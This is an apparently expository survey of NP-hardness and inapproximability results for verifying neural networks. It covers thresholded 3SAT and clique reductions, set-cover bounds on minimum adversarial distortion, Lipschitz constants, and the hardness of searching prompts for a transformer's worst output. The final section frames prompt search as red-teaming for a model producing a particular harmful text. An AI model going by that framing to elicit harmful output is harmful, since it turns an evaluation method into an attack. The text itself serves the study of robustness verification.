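Suppose that a reduction from an NP-hard problem produces networks with a score $s$ whose maximum is $T$ for yes instances and at most $T-\Gamma$ for no instances, where $\Gamma$ is positive and the reduction can compute both numbers. We can then add one more unit:

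$$s'(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(x)-(T-\Gamma)\big).$$

For yes instances, the highest value of $s'$ is $\Gamma$. For no instances, the number inside the ReLU is never positive, so $s'$ is 0 on every input.

Suppose a fast algorithm had an approximation factor $\alpha>0$ on these networks. For a yes instance, it would return an input that scores at least $\alpha\Gamma>0$, while for a no instance no input scores above zero. Checking whether the returned input scores above zero would therefore solve the NP-hard problem. This holds for any positive $\alpha$, even one that shrinks as the networks grow. A fast algorithm that certified an upper bound within any factor of the maximum would also solve the problem, because its bound would be exactly 0 for every no instance and at least $\Gamma$ for every yes instance.

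The clause networks show how little this requires. Their highest score is $m/3$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $(m-1)/3$ if it is not, because an unsatisfiable formula always leaves at least one clause false. So the maximum of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3g(x)-(m-1)\big)$$

is 1 or 0. The proof uses only the ordinary NP-hardness of 3SAT and does not need the PCP theorem. MAX-3SAT does need it, because a formula cannot subtract $m-1$ from the number of its own true clauses.

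With 600 clauses, coin tossing soon finds an input that scores 175 out of at most 200 on the original network. On the thresholded network, an input scores 0 whether it makes 500 or 599 clauses true. If only one assignment of the $n$ variables satisfies the formula, only one of the $2^n$ 0/1 inputs scores above zero. An evaluator who can read the weights can remove the last unit and search for inputs that raise the original score instead. This may produce an input that makes nearly all the clauses true, but its thresholded score is still 0.

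*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step in networks only three units wide. The network computes the number of false clauses, $u$, and a final unit returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$, which is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise.

### A clique network with one hidden layer

The extra ReLU makes the network one layer deeper, but one hidden layer is enough if the score may be negative. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show this with a reduction in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They start from a version of Clique in which each node has one of $k$ colours and the task is to find $k$ mutually linked nodes, one of each colour. The friendship construction for 3SAT already has this form if the three users from each clause share a colour.

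The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node. Each node has its own whole number, and the network adds up two kinds of term:

- For each colour, a node term equals 1 when the input is exactly the number of a node of that colour. It falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 and is 0 everywhere else.
- For each pair of colours, a link term equals 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two linked nodes. It falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4 from that sum.

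Each of these spikes takes three ReLUs. For a node with number $\omega$, the spike is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(8(x-\omega)+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(16(x-\omega))+\mathrm{ReLU}(8(x-\omega)-1).$$

The node numbers must form a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a link between nodes 1 and 4 would also reward selecting nodes 2 and 3, because both pairs add up to 5. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, 31, 45, 66, … avoids such collisions and grows slowly enough that the weights stay short.

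There are $k$ node terms and $k(k-1)/2$ link terms, and each lies between 0 and 1. If the graph contains a clique with one node of each colour, the numbers of its nodes make every term equal to 1, so the maximum is

$$T=k+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

Without such a clique, the maximum is at most $T-1$. If some input scored more than $T-1$, every term would be positive, so each input value would lie within 1/8 of some node's number. The sum of any two input values would then lie within 1/4 of the sum of their nodes' numbers, where the corresponding link term is positive only if the two nodes are linked. Every pair of selected nodes would therefore be linked, so they would form such a clique.

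For the three-clause formula used earlier to illustrate 3SAT, the graph has nine nodes and 22 links, so the network has three inputs and $3\times(9+22)=93$ ReLUs. If we number the literals in order, the first clause gets 1, 2 and 4, the second gets 8, 13 and 21, and the third gets 31, 45 and 66. The input (1, 13, 45) selects $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\lnot x_3$, which do not contradict each other, so it scores the maximum of 6. The input (4, 13, 45) selects $x_3$ instead of $x_1$. Because $x_3$ contradicts $\lnot x_3$, one link term is 0 and the score is 5.

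Changing the bias of the output unit is enough to extend the argument to any approximation factor. With a bias of $1-T$, the maximum is 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it does not. An algorithm with any approximation factor on networks with a positive maximum would have to return an input with a positive score whenever the clique exists. No input has a positive score otherwise, so checking the score of the returned input would reveal whether the clique exists. Approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is therefore NP-hard, even with one hidden layer and a box of allowed inputs.

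This shallow version needs negative scores. Froese and colleagues note that a polynomial-time test can determine whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero on every real input. If a reduction produced such networks with zero output everywhere for no-instances and nonzero output somewhere for yes-instances, we could use this test to solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. With a second hidden layer, a single ReLU can cut off the negative scores, and the test for zero becomes NP-hard too.

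The weighted cut networks in the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues already implied that approximating the maximum is NP-hard. The score is 0 when all the inputs are equal, so the maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is never negative, and it equals the largest total weight of any cut. With whole-number weights, this maximum is either 0 or at least 1, and it is NP-complete to decide which. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum when every weight is 1, but no guarantee is possible when the weights can be negative.

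Thresholding also replaced an earlier result on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) started from independent set, one of the hardest problems to approximate, and ruled out factors up to nearly the size of the network. That result assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. With thresholding, P ≠ NP is enough to rule out every factor. A network that returns zero everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and one that rises above zero somewhere has a positive constant, so if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm approximates the constant within any factor for networks with two hidden layers.

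### Exponentially large penalties

A large penalty can have much the same effect as a threshold when the goal is to minimise something. Artelt and colleagues study the search for a small change to an input $x$ that moves a model's output $h$ close to a requested value $y$. The quantity to minimise is

$$(h(x')-y)^2+\lambda\cdot\text{cost},$$

where $x'$ is the changed input, the cost measures the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost counts. They prove that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a value within a factor $2^{p(n)}$ of the smallest one, for any polynomial $p$. This holds even when the network has one hidden layer, with $n$ the number of its units, and the inputs are binary.

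The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a network that returns 0 for satisfying assignments and at least a huge number $M$ otherwise. Each variable has two input bits, one for the variable and one for its negation. For each clause, a hidden unit adds $M$ to the output if the bits for its three literals are all 0. For each variable, another hidden unit adds $M$ if both of its bits are 1, because a variable cannot be true and false at once. The search starts with every bit at 0 and has a target output of 0, with $\lambda=1$ and, for example, a penalty of 1 per flipped bit.

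Let $C$ be the largest possible cost and $F$ the factor that an algorithm guarantees. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives a value of at most $C$, so the algorithm must return an input with a value of at most $FC$. The construction sets $M=\sqrt{FC}+1$. Any input with a non-zero output then has a value of at least $M^2 > FC$, so the algorithm must return an input with output 0. That input gives us a satisfying assignment.

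A large $M$ takes few bits to write down. With 100 variables there are 200 bits to flip, and ruling out a factor of $2^{1000}$ takes an $M$ of 504 binary digits. The excluded factor is exponential rather than unlimited because flipping bits always incurs a penalty, which keeps the optimum above zero. No trained network has weights of that size, but a tiny $\lambda$ would have a similar effect by making the penalty for the change negligible next to any error in the output.

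This kind of hardness also occurs in models other than neural networks. Artelt and colleagues obtain the same factor for averages of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models, which average the labels of the stored examples closest to the input. For decision trees, they use one tree per clause, which returns a huge value when the clause is false. Their theorems do not cover continuous inputs. The clique reduction does, but for the plain maximum rather than this combined objective.

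### Where zero is set

Whether an approximation factor is possible depends partly on where the score has its zero. Changing the output bias of the clique network did not change which input is worst or how far any other input falls short of it, but it did change the ratio between their scores. In the three-clause example, (4, 13, 45) scores 5 out of 6 before the change and 0 out of 1 after it. With 40 colours, an input that misses a single link goes from 819 out of 820 to 0 out of 1.

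Additive error, the difference between the maximum and the value an algorithm finds, does not have this problem. The input that misses one link falls short by 1 under either bias. However, additive error depends on the scale of the output. Doubling all the output weights doubles the shortfall but leaves the ratio unchanged.

An evaluator cannot recover a guarantee by adding 100 to every network's score, because the reduction can lower the output bias by 100, making the maximum again either 1 or at most 0. Shifting the scores doesn't make the yes/no question easier either. Froese and colleagues prove that, for any fixed threshold $t$, deciding whether some input scores above $t$ is NP-hard. In the earlier example, adding 100 made approximation trivial only because those scores had to lie between 0 and 1.

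A ratio is therefore informative when the score has a natural minimum of zero, and a score of zero means nothing has gone wrong. The thresholded clause networks meet both conditions if we treat a positive score as a failure. The fact that no approximation factor is possible for them is not an artefact of the scale, because a maximum of 0 means the model never fails and a maximum of 1 means it fails completely on some input.

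### Scores between 0 and 1

Many failure scores are probabilities or proportions, so they lie between 0 and 1. Additive error is then on a fixed scale, and it is often more useful than an approximation factor. For example, it is useful to know that the highest probability of a harmful output is 0.3, give or take 0.05, but the tenfold difference between 0.000001 and 0.00001 may not matter.

If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm for general networks can guarantee a better additive error than a trivial one does. The thresholded clause score always lies between 0 and 1, since $3g(x)$ never exceeds $m$, and its maximum is exactly 0 or 1. An algorithm that estimated the maximum with an error below 1/2 would distinguish the two cases, so no fast algorithm can guarantee such an error if P ≠ NP. Answering 1/2 every time, without looking at the network, already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Similarly,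 no fast algorithm can guarantee to return an input whose score falls short of the maximum by less than 1, and every input falls short by at most 1.

Models often produce probabilities with a sigmoid, the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which comes close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. To adapt the construction, we can let

$$z=20\left(3g(x)-m+\tfrac12\right).$$

The highest value of $z$ is then 10 if the formula is satisfiable and at most $-10$ if it is not, so the highest probability is about 0.99995 in the first case and at most about 0.00005 in the second. The additive limit hardly changes. The multiplicative limit is now finite, because the two probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Replacing 20 with a larger weight raises that factor exponentially, much as a larger $M$ does in the proof by Artelt and colleagues.

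### Where the PCP theorem is still needed

Some networks are too restricted to apply a threshold to their own score. Suppose the score is the share of $m$ checks that a model fails, and each check depends on only three bits of the input. None of these checks can apply a threshold to the total, because a threshold would have to depend on all the bits. Any check that can fail does so for at least one of the eight settings of its bits, so a random input makes it fail with probability at least 1/8. On average, random inputs therefore reach at least 1/8 of the maximum score.

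Without the extra unit, the clause networks are a special case in which a true clause counts as a failed check, and random 0/1 inputs reach 7/8 of the maximum on average. Proving that no fast algorithm can guarantee more requires a gap that is a fixed fraction of $m$, which ordinary NP-hardness does not provide.

When the scale of the score is fixed, a larger gap also rules out larger additive errors. For a clause network with 600 clauses, ordinary NP-hardness separates a maximum of 200 from one of at most 199⅔, which rules out any guaranteed error below 1/6. Håstad's theorem separates 200 from values only slightly above 175, which rules out any guaranteed error below 12.5. The excluded error grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and Bournez and colleagues prove a similar limit for narrow networks.

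Proving that verification stays hard when the weights are noisy also requires a larger gap, because small random changes to all the weights and biases can add up to more than the 1/3 that separates the two cases under ordinary NP-hardness. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's formulas, for which the gap grows in proportion to $m$.

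## Approximating the smallest change that causes a failure

Most robustness scores for classifiers estimate the minimum distortion, such as the smallest change to an image's pixels that changes its label. Thresholding the score ruled out every approximation factor for the maximum, but it does not settle whether a fast algorithm can approximate this distance, because a threshold changes the scores of failing inputs and not their distance from the original input. A hardness proof for minimum distortion needs networks whose nearest failures lie at clearly different distances, and Weng and colleagues constructed such networks from instances of set cover.

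### From set cover to a network

A set-cover instance has $n$ elements and $d$ sets, and the goal is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every element. A greedy algorithm, which always adds the set containing the most elements still missing, needs at most $\ln n+1$ times as many sets as the best choice. For a thousand elements, that factor is about 7.9. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, so none can do noticeably better than the greedy one.

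The sets $S_1=\{1,2\}$, $S_2=\{2,3\}$ and $S_3=\{3,4\}$ together cover four elements, and the smallest cover is $S_1$ and $S_3$. The greedy algorithm starts with a three-way tie, and if it picks $S_2$ first, it needs all three sets.

The network has one input per set, and at first we allow only the values 0 (leave the set out) and 1 (pick it). Each element has a hidden unit, which outputs 1 if no picked set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The output unit subtracts these from 1:

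$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_1-u_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_2-u_3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_3)\big).$$

The output is positive only when every element is covered, and we count a positive output as a failure. The search starts at (0, 0, 0), where all four elements are uncovered and the output is 0. The input (1, 1, 0) leaves only element 4 uncovered, so the output is still 0. The input (1, 0, 1) covers all four elements, and the output is 1.

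Weng and colleagues measure a change by its $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. On binary inputs this is the number of sets picked, so the minimum distortion equals the size of the smallest cover, which is 2 here.

### Why real inputs need a different network

With real inputs, this network fails too easily. At (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), elements 2 and 3 count as fully covered and elements 1 and 4 as 60 per cent covered, so the network outputs 0.2. The total change is 1.8, less than the change of 2 needed to select a cover. The network also can't be used to prove hardness, because its failing inputs form a convex region, and linear programming quickly finds the point in such a region closest to the start in $\ell_1$ distance.

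The version for real inputs first passes each input through a function with a flat middle. With $\delta=1/d$, it computes

$$t_j=-\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-u_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j-1+\delta),$$

which is positive only if $u_j$ exceeds $1-\delta$. For each element, the network takes the maximum of $t_j$ over the sets that contain it, and its output is the minimum of these values over all elements. A positive output therefore requires every element to lie in some set whose input exceeds $1-\delta$. In the example $\delta$ is 1/3, so an input counts as picking its set only above 2/3.

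| Input | Total change | Output, first network | Output, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0 | 1/30 |

The last row shows that a failing input of the second network can also have a total change below 2. The reduction still works because the total shrinks by the same factor, $1-1/d$, for every cover. If the smallest cover has $k$ sets, any failing input has at least $k$ coordinates above $1-1/d$, and raising the coordinates for those $k$ sets to just above that level causes a failure. The minimum distortion is therefore $(1-1/d)k$, or 4/3 in the example, and an algorithm that approximates it within some factor also approximates the size of the smallest cover within that factor. So no fast algorithm approximates the minimum $\ell_1$ distortion within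 $(1-o(1))\ln n$ unless P = NP.

The theorem covers certified radii as well as attacks. A certified radius is a lower bound on the minimum distortion, and multiplying it by its guaranteed approximation factor gives an upper bound within the same factor of the minimum. This upper bound is enough to solve the gap problem, even though it doesn't come with a failing input.

### Elements or neurons?

Weng and colleagues use $n$ for the number of neurons in the network, whereas the set-cover result uses it for the number of elements. The difference is negligible for binary inputs because the network has one hidden unit per element.

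The second network needs more units to compute its maxima and minima. Each $t_j$ takes two ReLUs, and comparing two numbers takes at least one, as in $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. If $M$ is the sum of the sizes of all the sets, the network makes $M-1$ comparisons and has at least $2d+M-1$ ReLUs. In the example, which has four elements, that is 11. With 1,000 elements and 1,000 sets, and each element in 100 sets, the network has about 102,000 ReLUs. The natural logarithm of 102,000 is about 11.5, but the proof only gives $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

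If the network has $N\le n^c$ neurons, the proof rules out factors up to about $\tfrac1c\ln N$. Choosing the set-cover instances carefully brings the constant back to 1. The standard hardness constructions, from Uriel Feige's in the 1990s onwards, can make the number of sets an arbitrarily small power of the number of elements, so $\ln N$ is only slightly larger than $\ln n$. For general networks the constant hardly matters, because approximating within much larger factors is also hard.

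### A failure that always exists, but far away

The thresholded clause network from the previous section scores 1 on a satisfying assignment and 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. We can add one input $y$ and one unit that causes a failure at a distance $K\ge1$ whatever the formula:

$$F(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3g(\bar x)-(m-1)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-K+1).$$

Here $\bar x$ is $x$ with every coordinate clipped to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs per coordinate. A score of at least 1 counts as a failure. At the starting point, every $x_i$ is 1/2, $y$ is 0, and both terms are 0. Suppose we measure the size of a change by its $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest shift in any input.

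- If the formula is satisfiable, shifting each $x_i$ by 1/2 reaches a satisfying assignment, so the minimum distortion is at most 1/2.
- If it is unsatisfiable, the first term is always 0 and only $y\ge K$ causes a failure, so the minimum distortion is exactly $K$.

An algorithm with any factor below $2K$ would tell the two cases apart and solve 3SAT. $K$ can be exponentially large in the size of the network, because even a number with a thousand binary digits is short to write down. The same argument applies to the $\ell_1$ norm, where the nearby failure is at a distance of at most $n/2$ for $n$ variables, so it rules out factors below $2K/n$. It also applies to certified radii, because a radius within a factor below $2K$ of the truth would exceed 1/2 only for unsatisfiable formulas.

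The distant failure gives every network in the construction a finite minimum distortion. Without it, the algorithm would have to decide whether any failure exists, and an approximation factor would be meaningless for networks that never fail.

Real inputs usually have a limited range, which caps the factor. In an 8-bit image each pixel has a value from 0 to 255, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance between two different images is at least 1 and at most 255. To fit the construction into this range, we start from a black image, use the values 0 and 1 of some pixels as the truth values, and set $K=255$ for one further pixel. We first check whether the all-false assignment satisfies the formula, which is easy. If it doesn't, the nearest failure is 1 level away when the formula is satisfiable and 255 levels away when it is unsatisfiable. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 255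 on such images. An algorithm can achieve a factor of 255 without using the network at all, by always certifying a radius of one level.

The set-cover theorem still adds a hardness result for monotone networks, in which raising an input never lowers the output. The distant-failure construction does not cover these networks, because it uses negated variables and so is not monotone.

### Certified and exact distances in 2018

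Weng and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They certified radii with a fast method that replaces each ReLU by linear bounds, and compared them with the exact minimum distortion wherever Reluplex could compute it. Reluplex could do so only for very small networks, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits. The distances below are $\ell_\infty$ averages over 100 images, with pixel values scaled to a range of length 1.

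| Network | Certified radius | Exact minimum distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 2.5 |
| 3 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 3.0 |

These networks are too small to show that trained networks are much easier than the theorem suggests. For 20 to 60 neurons, $\ln n$ is only between 3.0 and 4.1. The theorem also concerns the $\ell_1$ norm, and the table has no exact values for that norm.

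For larger networks, the bound could be compared only with the failures that attacks found. On a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on small colour photographs, the average certified radius was 0.00134, while attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.0218. Both a loose bound and weak attacks could contribute to this 16-fold gap, and nobody could say how much was due to each. Later verification methods give tighter bounds.

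### The Lipschitz constant

One way to certify a radius is to bound how steeply the score can rise. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is the largest ratio of the size of a change in its output to the size of the change in its input that produced it. If the score at the starting point is $\Delta$ below the failure threshold, no change smaller than $\Delta/L$ can cause a failure.

For the two-unit network $s=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ from the first section, $L$ is 4 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by $\delta$ each can raise the score by $4\delta$. With a failure threshold of 1.5 and a start at (0.5, 0.5), the certified radius is $1.5/4=0.375$, which equals the minimum distortion. From (0.2, 0.6), where the score is 0.4, the radius is $1.1/4=0.275$, but the nearest failure is 0.575 away because the score has to fall before it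 can rise. Even the exact Lipschitz constant can therefore give a radius that is too small by a factor of about 2.

Overestimating $L$ makes the radius even smaller, but the radius remains valid. The crudest method multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. On a three-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues found that this method certified an average radius of 0.00007, compared with 0.022 for their own. Underestimating $L$ is worse, because it can make an unsafe radius appear safe. CLEVER, a robustness score that some of the same researchers had proposed, estimates $L$ from a sample of slopes, so it provides no certificate.

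*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) showed that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard for the Euclidean distance, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this to all $\ell_p$ norms. In their proof, $L$ is at least $8T^2$ if a graph contains the required clique and at most $8T^2-8$ if it does not, where $T$ is the maximum score of their clique network. In the three-clause example, $T=6$, so these values are 288 and 280. The relative gap shrinks as $T$ grows, so the proof does not rule out good approximations.

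The cut networks rule some of these out. In the network $\sum|x_i-x_j|$, with one term per link of a graph, the ordering of the inputs determines all the slopes. The $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute slopes, which is exactly twice the maximum cut. For a triangle with $x_1>x_2>x_3$, the slopes are 2, 0 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 4, twice the two links in the maximum cut. The limits for MAX-CUT therefore also apply to the $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of networks with one hidden layer. Guaranteeing more than 16/17 of it, or about 0.941, is NP-hard by the older result, and the limit falls to about 0.878 if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

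The choice of norm makes a large difference here. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the Lipschitz constant of the same network is the largest single slope, which equals the largest number of links at any node. Froese and colleagues prove that the $\ell_1$ constant is computable in polynomial time for all input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative. For input-convex networks with one hidden layer, they also give a randomised algorithm that approximates the constant in other norms to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of units but exponentially with the number of inputs.

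With two hidden layers and no restriction on the weights, thresholding rules out approximation within any factor. The earlier reduction in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* built its gap into the slope. It starts from the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no links between them. Each node has a unit that switches on only if the input picks that node and none of its neighbours, and each active unit adds 1 to the size of the gradient. The steepest slope therefore equals the size of the largest such set, so the local Lipschitz constant is as hard to approximate as that size.

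### Quadratic classifiers

For some simpler models, a fast algorithm does approximate the minimum distortion. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) studied classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial, with changes measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The linear case is easy to solve exactly. Moving each coordinate of the input $x$ by $\delta$ in the direction that pushes the score $b\cdot x+c$ toward the opposite sign changes the score by $\delta\sum|b_i|$, so the minimum distortion is $|b\cdot x+c|/\sum|b_i|$.

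Finding the exact smallest change that flips the sign of a quadratic polynomial is NP-hard. Given a distance $\delta$, the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues either certifies that no change of size up to $\delta$ flips the sign or finds one of size at most $C\delta\sqrt{\log n}$ that does, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is a constant. Running the algorithm with different values of $\delta$ gives the size of the smallest change to within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

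The method resembles the Goemans–Williamson algorithm for MAX-CUT. It replaces the change in each input with a vector of length at most $\delta$, and each product of two changes with the inner product of their vectors. Semidefinite programming then finds the vectors that move the score furthest towards a change of sign. Actual input changes are a special case of such vectors, so if no choice of vectors can flip the sign, no change of up to $\delta$ in each input can.

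Otherwise the algorithm sets aside each vector's component along a reference vector that represents the constant 1, then turns the vectors back into numbers by projecting what remains onto a random Gaussian direction. The projections reproduce every product on average, so the average score equals the optimum of the semidefinite program, and a single draw scores at least that high with constant probability. But some projections are longer than $\delta$. Each behaves like a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of at most $\delta$, and the largest of $n$ such variables is of order $\delta\sqrt{\log n}$. For the 784 pixels of a small digit image, the largest projection rarely exceeds about $4\delta$.

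The ring of five nodes from the section on cuts gives an example. Let the score be

$$1+z_1z_2+z_2z_3+z_3z_4+z_4z_5+z_5z_1,$$

where the $z_i$ are changes to an input that the model handles correctly. With changes of $\pm\delta$, at most four of the five products can be negative, so the lowest score is $1-3\delta^2$, which reaches zero at $\delta\approx0.577$. Vectors 144 degrees apart lower the score to about $1-4.05\delta^2$, so the algorithm certifies only distances below about 0.497. The semidefinite program overestimates the possible drop in the score by a factor of 1.35, but the certified distance is only a factor of 1.16 too small. The second factor is the square root of the first because the drop grows with the square of the distance.

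This square root also links the algorithm to a known hardness result. Without linear and squared terms, approximating the distance within a factor of order $\gamma$ is equivalent to approximating the maximum of the quadratic form within a factor of order $\gamma^2$. The best fast algorithms for that maximum achieve a factor of order $\log n$, or $\sqrt{\log n}$ for the distance. Awasthi and colleagues cite a proof that no fast algorithm achieves $\log^c n$ for the maximum, for a certain constant $c>0$. The proof assumes that some problems in NP take longer than quasi-polynomial time, meaning $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The best factor a fast algorithm can achieve for the distance therefore lies between $(\log n)^{c/2}$ and $(\log n)^{1/2}$. These limits may be some way apart, since $c$ could be small, but both grow far more slowly than the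 exponential factors for ReLU networks.

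## Searching prompts for a language model's worst output

A language model's input is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Searching for the worst-case prompt means choosing up to $L$ tokens to maximize the failure score of the model's output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20}=10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

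However, the number of prompts alone does not make the search hard. If each token added a fixed amount to the score, we could choose the best token for each position separately. Whether such shortcuts exist depends on how the model combines the tokens.

### One attention layer and two

Most language models are transformers, which combine tokens through attention. An attention head gives the token at each position $i$ a positive weight $w_i$ and a value $v_i$, and outputs the weighted average $\sum w_iv_i/\sum w_i$. The weights also depend on the last token, which we keep fixed for now. The output exceeds a level $\lambda$ exactly when

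$$\sum_i w_i(v_i-\lambda)>0,$$

and each term of this sum depends on one token only. With 20 free positions, checking one level takes 2 million terms instead of $10^{100}$ prompts, and bisection on $\lambda$ then finds the maximum. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, uses this method to compute the exact worst case for one head when each position has a list of permitted tokens. If the last token can vary too, it is enough to repeat the calculation for each candidate.

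The problem can become harder when the tokens vary continuously. Ataei lets the token vectors range over boxes and proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, because the formula for the attention weights multiplies the last token's vector by the other token's. Ataei also uses a reduction from MAX-CUT to prove that no fast algorithm can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range unless P = NP.

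For text, a second attention layer is enough to remove the shortcut. The first layer can pass information between positions, so changing one token also changes the weights and values of other tokens in the second layer. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) encodes MAX-CUT in a model with two layers of one head each. It proves that certifying that no allowed prompt produces an unwanted output is co-NP-complete, which means that deciding whether some prompt does is NP-complete. The problem is also hard for a single layer with two heads, although the score may then miss its threshold by an exponentially small amount.

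### Encoding 3SAT in a prompt

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem about prompts that make a model perform a task. A task is a list of queries with their required answers, and the same prompt precedes every query. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the required answer, averaged over the queries. Deciding whether some prompt of limited length has a loss at or below a given threshold is NP-complete, even with a single query. In red-teaming, the required answer to that query could be a particular harmful text. A loss of at most $\ln 2$ then means that the model produces this text with probability at least 1/2.

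Given a 3SAT formula with $N$ variables and $M$ clauses, the reduction builds a vocabulary with one token per variable, one per clause, and one that ends the output. The query is the token for the first clause. The required answer is the remaining clause tokens in order, followed by the end token.

The attention layer averages over the text so far, which gives each token's share of the text. A variable counts as true if its token's share is above $1/N$ and false if its token is absent. After each clause token, the transformer favours the next token of the required answer only if that clause is true.

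Take the earlier formula

$$(x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_2\lor\lnot x_4)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3\lor x_4).$$

The prompt sets $x_1$ and $x_4$ to true and the other variables to false by repeating the tokens for $x_1$ and $x_4$ many times. The first clause is true, so the model continues with the second clause token. The second clause is false, so the model does not continue with the third. If the prompt repeats the tokens for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ instead, all three clauses are true and the model completes the answer. The shares of the $N$ variables cannot all exceed $1/N$, so the reduction checks the all-true assignment separately.

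The constants in the published proof need adjusting. The proof penalises clause tokens that belong to other steps, but does not account for earlier parts of the answer also triggering this penalty. Using a larger penalty and repeating the variables' tokens more times fixes the proof.

The instance consists of the transformer with all its weights, the task, the loss threshold and the length limit. The vocabulary and the transformer grow with the formula, so the theorem is about a family of models, not any single model.

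### The gap in the same encoding

Yu and colleagues do not discuss approximation, but their construction already contains a gap in the probability of the required answer. If the formula is satisfiable, some prompt makes this probability close to 1. If it is unsatisfiable, every prompt leaves some clause false. At that clause, $N+1$ other tokens score at least as high as the correct next token, so the probability of the whole answer is at most $1/(N+2)$.

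Changing the output weights widens this gap. The correct token's score before conversion to a probability is above $M$ when its clause is true and at most 0 when it is false. We can multiply all these scores by a factor $K$ and give one wrong token a constant score of $KM/2$. The best prompt then produces the answer with probability close to 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and at most $e^{-KM/2}$ if it is not. With 20 clauses and $K=10$, the second probability is below $10^{-43}$. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a prompt whose success probability is within even an exponentially large factor of the best.

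The limit is milder if the score is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first given the correct preceding tokens. The highest possible score equals the largest share of clauses that can be true together, so Håstad's limit of 7/8 applies.

### Prompt length and precision

These problems are in NP if the prompt's length is limited, because running the model on a successful prompt then verifies it quickly. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that without a limit, no algorithm can decide for every transformer whether some text makes it output 1. The proof uses transformers that check whether a text describes a tiling in which neighbouring tiles match. Such tilings can record the steps of any computer program, so deciding whether a complete one exists is as hard as deciding whether a program ever halts.

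If prompts have a length limit, the problem's complexity depends on how the limit is written in the instance. If it is written as a row of marks, one per token, the instance is at least as long as the longest allowed prompt, and the problem is NP-complete. If it is written as an ordinary number, 31 digits are enough to allow prompts of $10^{30}$ tokens. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, so no fast algorithm solves it, even if P = NP. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

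The problem is decidable even without a length limit if the transformer uses fixed precision, meaning that every number has the same limited number of bits. But Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it can require an exponential amount of memory. They construct transformers of size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens, which is about $3\times10^{38}$ for $n=7$.

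| Source | Attention layers in the hardness proof | Precision | Prompt length | Deciding whether any prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One | Logarithmic | Polynomial | NP-complete |
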